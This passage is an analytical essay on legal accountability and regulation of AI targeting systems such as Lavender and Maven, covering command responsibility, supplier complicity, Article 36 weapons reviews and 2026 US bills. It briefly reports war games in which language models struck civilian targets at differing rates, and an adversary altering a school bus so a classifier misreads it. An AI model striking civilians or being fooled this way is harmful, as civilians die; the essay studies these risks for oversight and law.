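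The "should have known" standard of command responsibility seems to cover a general who never asked how often the AI system's target list was wrong. On the usual reading, however, a superior is liable only for a crime that a subordinate committed. If the officers who approved the names honestly believed that the people listed were lawful targets, there may be no crime for which the general could be liable.

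It may therefore be easier to charge the general for giving the order. According to +972's sources, whose account the IDF disputes, officers were allowed to adopt a list of 37,000 names without examining the intelligence. A general who approves such a policy and knows the error rate can expect thousands of the people on the list to be there by mistake. The argument that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events is much stronger against this general than against an officer who approves one name.

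The ICC may have to consider such questions. In November 2024 it issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The allegations include that they were responsible, as civilian superiors, for intentional attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that a trial could let the court examine attacks that used AI, but lists many conditions, including enforcement of the warrants.

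### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

The idea of a responsibility gap comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) warned that such weapons might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, so that nobody could be criminally liable. With an AI decision-support system, a person approves each strike, and supporters often treat that approval as enough to close the gap.

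Woodcock and Dorsey think it is incomplete because AI spreads knowledge across an organisation and hides how that knowledge reached the person who decided. In Karim's case, an engineer may know that frequent phone changes raise the score, and a data officer may know that displaced families change phones frequently. A colonel knows the error rate, while the officer who approves the strike sees only a name and the number 88. Together they know enough to save Karim, but criminal law does not usually combine what several people know to establish one guilty mind. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that AI makes legal responsibility harder to attribute but does not remove it.

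Pacholska argues that legal responsibility depends on whether the commander met the duty to verify, wherever the wrong information came from. This works well for holding the state responsible, since all of these people belong to the same army. It also works for the officer in the opening example, who knew the error rate. It works less well for criminal charges if the army told the officer only that the system had passed its tests. That officer may have been careless but was not aware of the risk, and the colonel who was aware of it did not approve the strike.

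The Kunduz case shows that this gap between careless and criminal conduct is older than AI. Hathaway and Khan, who studied more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties, argue that the law judges each incident separately and has no way to deal with recurring errors. They doubt that prosecuting more individuals would reduce mistakes caused by a faulty system, and put more weight on the state's duty to correct it. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) similarly argues that errors involving AI usually come from a series of linked human and machine failures, and that accountability should cover the whole system. AI can increase the number of approvals, and more approvals made with the same carelessness mean more deaths for which nobody is criminally liable.

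### Can logs close it?

Software can also make responsibility easier to establish. A targeting platform could record who set the threshold, which version of the model produced a score, what the screen displayed, which files the officer opened and how long the approval took. Investigators would have much less evidence if an army passed targets on paper or by voice. Chatham House, the British policy institute, notes that digital technology can help prove intent.

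In Karim's case, a log might show that a warning about the error rate appeared at 14:02, that the officer approved the strike 20 seconds later, and that nobody opened Karim's file. That would be strong evidence of a failure to verify and some evidence of recklessness. A log showing that the warning never appeared might clear the officer. Neither log would prove what the officer believed. Someone may open a file for ten minutes without reading it, and officers who know that the system records their actions may click on files to protect themselves.

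Investigators also need access to the logs, which the army owns and can classify or delete. A recorded score is of limited use if engineers have since replaced the model that produced it. Hathaway and Khan list incomplete or inaccurate strike logs and units that investigated themselves among the weaknesses of past US inquiries. Even surviving records can be insufficient. The analyst's 2019 remarks, for example, do not show that anyone who planned the Minab strike knew about the school.

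### Could a company be an accomplice?

Two publications from late October 2026 address the responsibility of companies that supply these systems. *Contemporary accomplices?*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, examines whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict*, a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, examines when, if ever, industry can be held accountable for violations of international humanitarian law.

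The ICC could not try the company itself. According to *Of Code and Consequence*, states rejected a proposal to cover companies, partly because many national legal systems did not recognise corporate crime. Prosecutors would have to charge individuals, as they did after the Second World War. In 1946 a British military court convicted the owner of a pesticide firm and his deputy of supplying Zyklon B gas to the SS knowing it was being used to murder prisoners. It acquitted a technician who had no influence over the supply, and a junior software engineer could raise a similar defence.

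Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute is one of two clauses that could make an executive at a targeting-software company criminally liable today. It covers anyone who aids or abets a crime, including by providing the means, but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Hassan and Osman, in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, think that people who supply autonomous weapons used in crimes are highly likely to be liable under this clause. That seems too confident for targeting software, because an executive will say the purpose was to earn money and help the customer attack lawful targets. *Arms Transfer Complicity Under the Rome Statute* examines the same difficulty with arms traders, who may knowingly contribute to atrocities without clearly being accomplices in law.

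Article 25(3)(d) covers contributions to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. An intentional contribution is enough if the contributor knows that the group intends to commit the crime, even if the contributor does not share the group's purpose. The standard may be lower outside the ICC. In the case of Charles Taylor, the former Liberian president who helped rebels in Sierra Leone, a UN-backed court held in 2013 that accomplices need only be aware of a substantial likelihood that their acts will assist a crime.

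AI companies differ most from traditional arms dealers in how much they may know about the use of their products. A dealer who has delivered a crate of rifles may never hear how the buyer used them. SIPRI expects many AI products to need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use, and some armies to depend on the suppliers' advice. If a company's engineers learned that officers were approving names without checking and that a tenth of the names were wrong, and the company then sent an update that doubled the length of the list, its executives would be in far more legal danger than on the day they signed the contract. An update that added a check for schools would count in their favour. Because such knowledge increases their legal risk, companies also have a reason not to ask how customers use their products.

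Even the executives who sent that update might escape liability, because a person can be an accomplice only if someone else committed a crime. If the officer who approved the strike on Karim lacked the intent that the Rome Statute requires, the supplier cannot have aided that crime. Officers are hard to convict for mistaken strikes, and this protects companies as well. A contract that makes the army responsible for the quality of its data may also help the company's defence, though it does not bind a criminal court.

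### Proof and jurisdiction

Nasu (2025) observes that violations in war are hard to prove even when they are flagrant, as in Ukraine. A case against a supplier would be harder to prove, since prosecutors would need the army's targeting records, the company's internal messages, and evidence that the software made a real difference to the strike. It is doubtful that the software made such a difference in the Minab case.

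The ICC can normally try only crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by its nationals. Palestine is a member, so the court claims jurisdiction over strikes in Gaza, though Israel disputes this. An American executive could in principle face charges for assisting a crime there. The United States and Iran are not members, so the court has no jurisdiction in Minab unless Iran accepts it. The United States has also imposed sanctions on the court, and *Artificial Sanctions* (Thorne, 2025) discusses how they could affect the court's use of AI and digital evidence.

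National courts could try some of these cases, but an army's own government is often unwilling to prosecute. In 2026 the Israeli army ended its inquiry into the drone strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza in April 2024. According to Justice in Conflict's *If Israel won’t prosecute those responsible for the World Central Kitchen Attack* (2026), the army decided against a criminal investigation and gave no explanation. The article calls on the countries whose citizens died to prosecute instead. If all the victims of the strike that killed Karim were local, his family would have no such country to turn to. Any foreign prosecutors would still need the logs from the army that killed him.

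## What legal reviews and rules govern these systems?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (AP I) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine, before fielding it, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The state may not field it if every use would be unlawful. If only some uses would be, the reviewers set conditions, such as keeping a large bomb away from towns.

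More than 170 states have this duty because they joined the treaty, but most do not seem to carry it out. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty but do conduct reviews. US officials treat them as a matter of policy and deny that customary law requires them. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews are the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not describe them as an obligation.

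The ICRC argues that a duty to review also follows from the Geneva Conventions, which both countries have joined and which oblige states to ensure respect for their rules. Buchan agrees that the conventions require a review before a state fields a new system, but he does not think they require the earlier reviews that Article 36 requires during study and development. Governments usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can seldom tell how thorough a review was or whether it took place.

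### Does software that only recommends need a review?

Lavender can harm people only if someone carries out a strike, so it is hard to call it a weapon. It falls under Article 36 only if it is a "means" or "method" of warfare, and the treaty defines neither term. Justin McClelland, who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces, proposed a definition of "means" in 2003 that many lawyers use. It covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it, such as a mine-clearing vehicle.

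Klonowska (2022), a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, wants states to stop treating Article 36 as a review of weapons alone and to review "technologies of warfare". She proposes four criteria:

- whether the item's use could break international law;
- whether it forms an integral part of critical military decisions, such as targeting;
- whether it gives staff processed information that they can act on, instead of simply displaying what a sensor picks up;
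- whether the armed force intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities.

A drone camera that shows trucks outside the warehouse would fail Klonowska's third criterion. Software that labels the warehouse an ammunition store would meet all four. A language model that condenses thirty reports about the warehouse into one paragraph probably would too, because it affects which details the commander sees. The first criterion is awkward for choosing what to review, since a state often cannot know whether software risks unlawful strikes until someone has reviewed it. The other three are easier to apply, because officials can judge them from a description of the system and its purpose.

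Buchan reaches a similar result using McClelland's definition. He counts Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and the Gospel as means of warfare because they help staff find the people and buildings to attack, even though people make the final decisions. He excludes software that only maps terrain or helps pilots navigate.

The jump in Israeli target production that Aviv Kochavi described is a large change in offensive capability. A government that wanted to avoid reviews could argue that a recommendation has no direct impact because an officer has to accept it first, but a mine-clearing vehicle also has no effect on the enemy until troops advance through the gap.

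State practice is less settled than the academic argument. The Netherlands and Switzerland said in 2017 that what counts as a means of warfare, apart from weapons, "is up for debate". Many states now review cyber tools, which shows that software can fall under Article 36. But those tools cause disruption, and Klonowska accepts that software for passive spying falls outside the duty to review. A targeting system lies between the two, because it collects information that someone else uses to attack.

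US policy requires legal reviews only for weapons and weapon systems, so Maven would need one only if it counted as an integral part of a weapon. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as a single weapon because it identifies and intercepts rockets in one unbroken sequence. In Maven, an officer's approval interrupts that sequence. If a customer removed the approval step, US policy would clearly require a review of the whole system. The approval step can therefore exempt the software from review even when the officer spends only 20 seconds on each target and the software's errors matter almost as much as they would without him.

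### What would a useful review test?

Article 36 does not prescribe a review method. According to Buchan, reviewers should assess a system's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse. For decision-support systems, expected use includes the people who use them and their workload. If an army plans for each officer to approve 200 names in a shift, testing the software with one careful analyst under no time pressure would reveal little about the strikes that will follow.

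Reviewers of the software that gave Karim, the electrician, a score of 88 would need to know whom the engineers labelled as fighters in the training data, and how many civilians score above the threshold, with a separate figure for displaced families. They would also need to run the software with ordinary staff at wartime speed and count how many planted errors the staff catch. They could then approve the system on conditions, such as forbidding staff to lower the threshold, requiring evidence from a source other than phone data before any strike, and limiting use to the region where the tests took place.

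Buchan lists several reasons why such tests may mislead. Engineers cannot always explain a neural network's answers, so a good record in distinguishing civilians from combatants may be "more luck than judgement". Training data may be biased or incomplete. Some systems keep learning after testing ends. An enemy can also tamper with a system's inputs, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military vehicle. If engineers cannot resolve these doubts, Buchan says, reviewers may have to restrict the system to stable and predictable settings or reject it. Human Rights Watch adds that simulations only partly show how a system fails.

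The review also has to cover more than IHL, because Article 36 refers to any international law that binds the state. Software that uses phone data on most of Gaza's residents raises questions about the right to privacy, and lawyers disagree about how far that right applies in war.

A state that buys a system cannot rely on the seller's review or another government's. Britain conducts its own review even when another country's forces already use the equipment. NATO members that receive Maven from the United States or Palantir would each have to conduct their own review if they are parties to AP I and accept that the platform is a means of warfare.

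### When does a changed model need a new review?

In Buchan's view, an existing system becomes "new" under Article 36 when it is materially changed. On this view, a state must review defensive software again if it is modified so that it can attack an enemy's network, but not an AI-enabled drone that is made lighter to save fuel. Some governments go further. Britain requires another review after any change in a system's use or capability, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service.

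Maven's switch from Claude to other language models in 2026 is a hard case for the "material change" standard. A swap is better read as material whenever the earlier approval depended on how the old model performed, even though an official could say that the platform's function stayed the same because the new models still summarise reports and draft options. If a review had found that Claude misstated one intelligence report in a hundred, that finding would not apply to Grok. In Drinkall's war games, models with identical instructions differed severalfold in how often they struck civilian targets.

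Retraining a classifier for a new region raises the same problem, and so does lowering a threshold, even though nobody has to change any code. An officer who lowers it from 80 to 70 changes who is on the list, and that would count as a change in use under the British wording.

A full legal review of every weekly update would be impossible. An army could instead keep a fixed set of test cases, including displaced families and schools with outdated military labels, and run them after each update. Lawyers would review the system again only if its error rates rose above the limits in the original approval. This would catch known kinds of failure with little work, but it would miss any that nobody had thought to include.

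### What national policies cover

The best-known US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. It focuses on people who use such weapons to select and engage targets, so it largely leaves out software that helps staff build a target list days earlier. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that extending the directive to mission planning would be a "big change".

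British and NATO policies are broader but less specific. Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024 that applies throughout defence, including to decision support. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles of responsible use, which also apply to targeting software: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. But a principle such as "reliability" does not specify what share of wrong names on a target list is acceptable, and each member remains legally responsible for its own strikes.

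Israel has mainly said publicly that it supports legal reviews and, in a 2024 IDF account, that an analyst and a senior officer check every suggestion. It does not appear to have published a policy on error rates, thresholds or how long officers must spend on a target. Its statement on legal reviews referred to "new weapons", so it does not establish whether anyone reviewed Lavender.

### Where the international talks stand

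States discuss the two technologies in separate forums. Decision support comes up in a UN process on AI in the military domain. Under General Assembly resolution 80/58, governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva in June 2026 for informal exchanges rather than treaty negotiations.

The talks on autonomous weapons are older and closer to a treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members normally decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The convention's Review Conference in November 2026 gave states a chance to begin negotiating a treaty. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender or Maven as long as a person approves each target.

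Governments have also made political commitments on military AI in general, including a declaration the United States launched in 2023 and the outcome documents of a series of summits on responsible military AI. None of these creates new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch says their abstract language of "responsibility" may obscure duties states already have.

In a study for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun write that states could add decision support to their work on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach. Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options, and that the choice depends on political appetite. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, draw on what they have learned from autonomous weapons, and commission research on the gaps.

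Adding decision support to the existing talks would involve diplomats who already understand human control, but it could delay a treaty that has been under debate for more than a decade. A separate process could deal with databases, thresholds and reviewers' workload, issues that hardly arise with a missile that finds its own target. *Stop Saying “AI”*, a paper from February 2026, supports this approach, arguing that debates about regulation should concern particular types of system and their uses because AI is a general technology, like electricity. A rule for "military AI" would have to fit both a program that orders spare parts and one that rates people as targets.

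### What humanitarian groups propose

The ICRC's treaty proposals concern autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the ICRC published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain (ICRC, 2026). Its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), calls on states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Six days later, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should take hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). This broader wording could include targeting software. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) treats decision support, autonomous weapons and cyber operations as already subject to IHL.

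Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision, goes much further. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, it calls on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. The group says those rules should prevent such systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and make them traceable. The rules should also require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results, and let people refuse to have their personal data fed into the systems.

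Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, want a similar moratorium until states meet conditions on data, human control and transparency. One condition is that a system's speed and scale stay within what its users can mentally handle, which is relevant to an officer with 200 names to approve.

Some of these demands would be difficult to apply. An army could say that its analyst's judgement, rather than the software, was the "primary basis" for a strike, even if the analyst only listened for a male voice. A resident of Gaza has no practical way to stop an enemy army from using his phone records. The campaign group also wants companies to protect his right to object to this use, which might work where the data passes through a foreign supplier. A complete halt would also cover easy and urgent cases, such as software that points out a rocket launcher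 in open country.

### The bills before Congress

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The table draws on Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Chris Coons, Jack Reed | Certification and testing, with more human judgement where the risk to life is greater |
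| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Adam Schiff | A named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements; tests with a realistic civilian presence |
| AI Guardrails Act | Elissa Slotkin | Bans on AI in nuclear launches, on domestic surveillance and on lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Kirsten Gillibrand | Extra human review of uncertain outputs; audit records for high-consequence uses |
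| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Mark Kelly | Operators who understand the system and its context; retention of records on targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Mark Kelly, Tom Cotton | A study of how AI affects the skills and performance of personnel |

Parts of these bills went into the Senate committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Commanders would have to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes being able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the system's use of force. The Pentagon would also have to test systems in realistic conditions, keep a repository of failures and train staff to question or override outputs. The draft includes Slotkin's three bans but not the waiver her bill allowed for autonomous weapons.

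The definition of "ultimate human responsibility" fits drones better than software that produces target lists. Software that recommends a warehouse as a target does not use force, so an officer has no use of force to terminate. An officer who can reject the recommendation may appear to meet the requirement even if he knows little about the building. González, a critic of similar language in Slotkin's bill, told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" human judgement undefined creates a loophole. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

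The House version covers decision support more explicitly. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover AI that can "materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including in target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations. The revised policy would have to address testing, training, traceability and human intervention, but the Pentagon would decide how strict to be. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Representative Sara Jacobs backed both sections.

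The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text that negotiators had drawn from both versions. The sections described here come from the summer drafts, and the negotiators could change or drop them. A compromise becomes law only after both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

Congress can also demand information without passing a law. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Answers on how often reviewers reject a recommendation, or how old the average target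 record is, would be useful whichever bill passes.

### The case against new rules

Existing law already covers every strike that software recommends, as it covers a strike based on an informant's tip. The failure to verify the Minab school was unlawful under that law, and no rule on AI was needed to make it so. On this view, governments should enforce existing law rather than write a new treaty, because a treaty might imply that the old duties did not apply to software, and states that ignore those duties would probably ignore the treaty too.

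The argument that existing law already covers AI targeting is a good answer to the claim that it takes place in a legal vacuum, but a weaker case against adding rules on testing and records. Which precautions are "feasible" depends on circumstances that armies keep secret, so a duty to measure error rates and keep logs would help investigators apply the existing law.

Military critics worry about the drawbacks of restraint. David Deptula, the retired general who criticised the limit of zero expected civilian deaths, doubts that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency would suit a war with a power such as China, which would be much faster and larger. His remarks in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* concern a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, but they apply equally to rules that slow down AI. Bill Bender, a former chief information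 officer of the US Air Force, favours oversight by Congress but warns against unnecessary limits. He expects lawmakers to find it hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

New rules could also lead to civilian deaths if they kept an army from using software that finds schools, hospitals or families on its target list. The campaign group Article 36 replies that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh actual harm. That describes Gaza fairly, but it does not justify banning a tool that only removes targets, and the group's proposed halt would arguably still allow such a tool. According to another article in Just Security, tools to better protect civilians remain underfunded, a problem that restrictions alone would not solve.

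### Which proposals address Gaza and Minab?

The table matches reported failures with the proposals that would deal with them most directly. The assessments are judgements based on the proposals' text.

| Reported failure | Most relevant proposal | What would remain unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza: engineers included civil defence workers in Lavender's training data | A legal review that checks the labels | Governments may deny that Article 36 covers the software |
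| Gaza: officers lowered the threshold when targets ran out | A new review after any change of use, as in Britain | Someone has to enforce it in the middle of a war |
| Gaza: officers spent 20 seconds on a target | Human Rights Watch's condition on speed and scale | Nobody has defined how much time is enough |
| Gaza: the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking suspect | The existing rule on proportionality | Enforcement |
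| Minab: the database entry was about a decade old | Human Rights Watch's condition against unreliable data | The entry came from people, so rules on AI may miss it |
| Minab: staff expected Maven to flag old records | Senate provisions on realistic tests and training | Staff may trust the next safeguard too much |
| Minab: no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Kelly's bill, which would protect the Pentagon's civilian-harm office in law | The office also needs staff and influence |

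None of the Senate bills limits the pace of strikes, and Just Security finds that they contain little about AI's role in target development. Both gaps matter for Minab, where the main error occurred in target development and the first day's workload left little time to find it. The bills also do not systematically require the Pentagon to assess the risks to civilians before fielding an AI system, or to review AI's role after a strike harms civilians.

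American legislation does not bind the Israeli army, so it would do little about Lavender. Congress could attach conditions to exports of targeting software, but Just Security notes that the United States has no clear framework for transfers of military AI like its policies on conventional arms. If Israel had accepted a moratorium on AI target recommendations, the reported use of Lavender would have stopped. A moratorium probably would not have saved the school in Minab, since analysts had put the site in the database long before Maven recommended it.

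A rule on the age of target records would have been more useful there, and it would not need to mention AI. The Pentagon's internal rules reportedly already required regular rechecks. Congress could make that requirement law and prohibit planned strikes on fixed targets unless the file shows who last compared the record with a recent image, and when.
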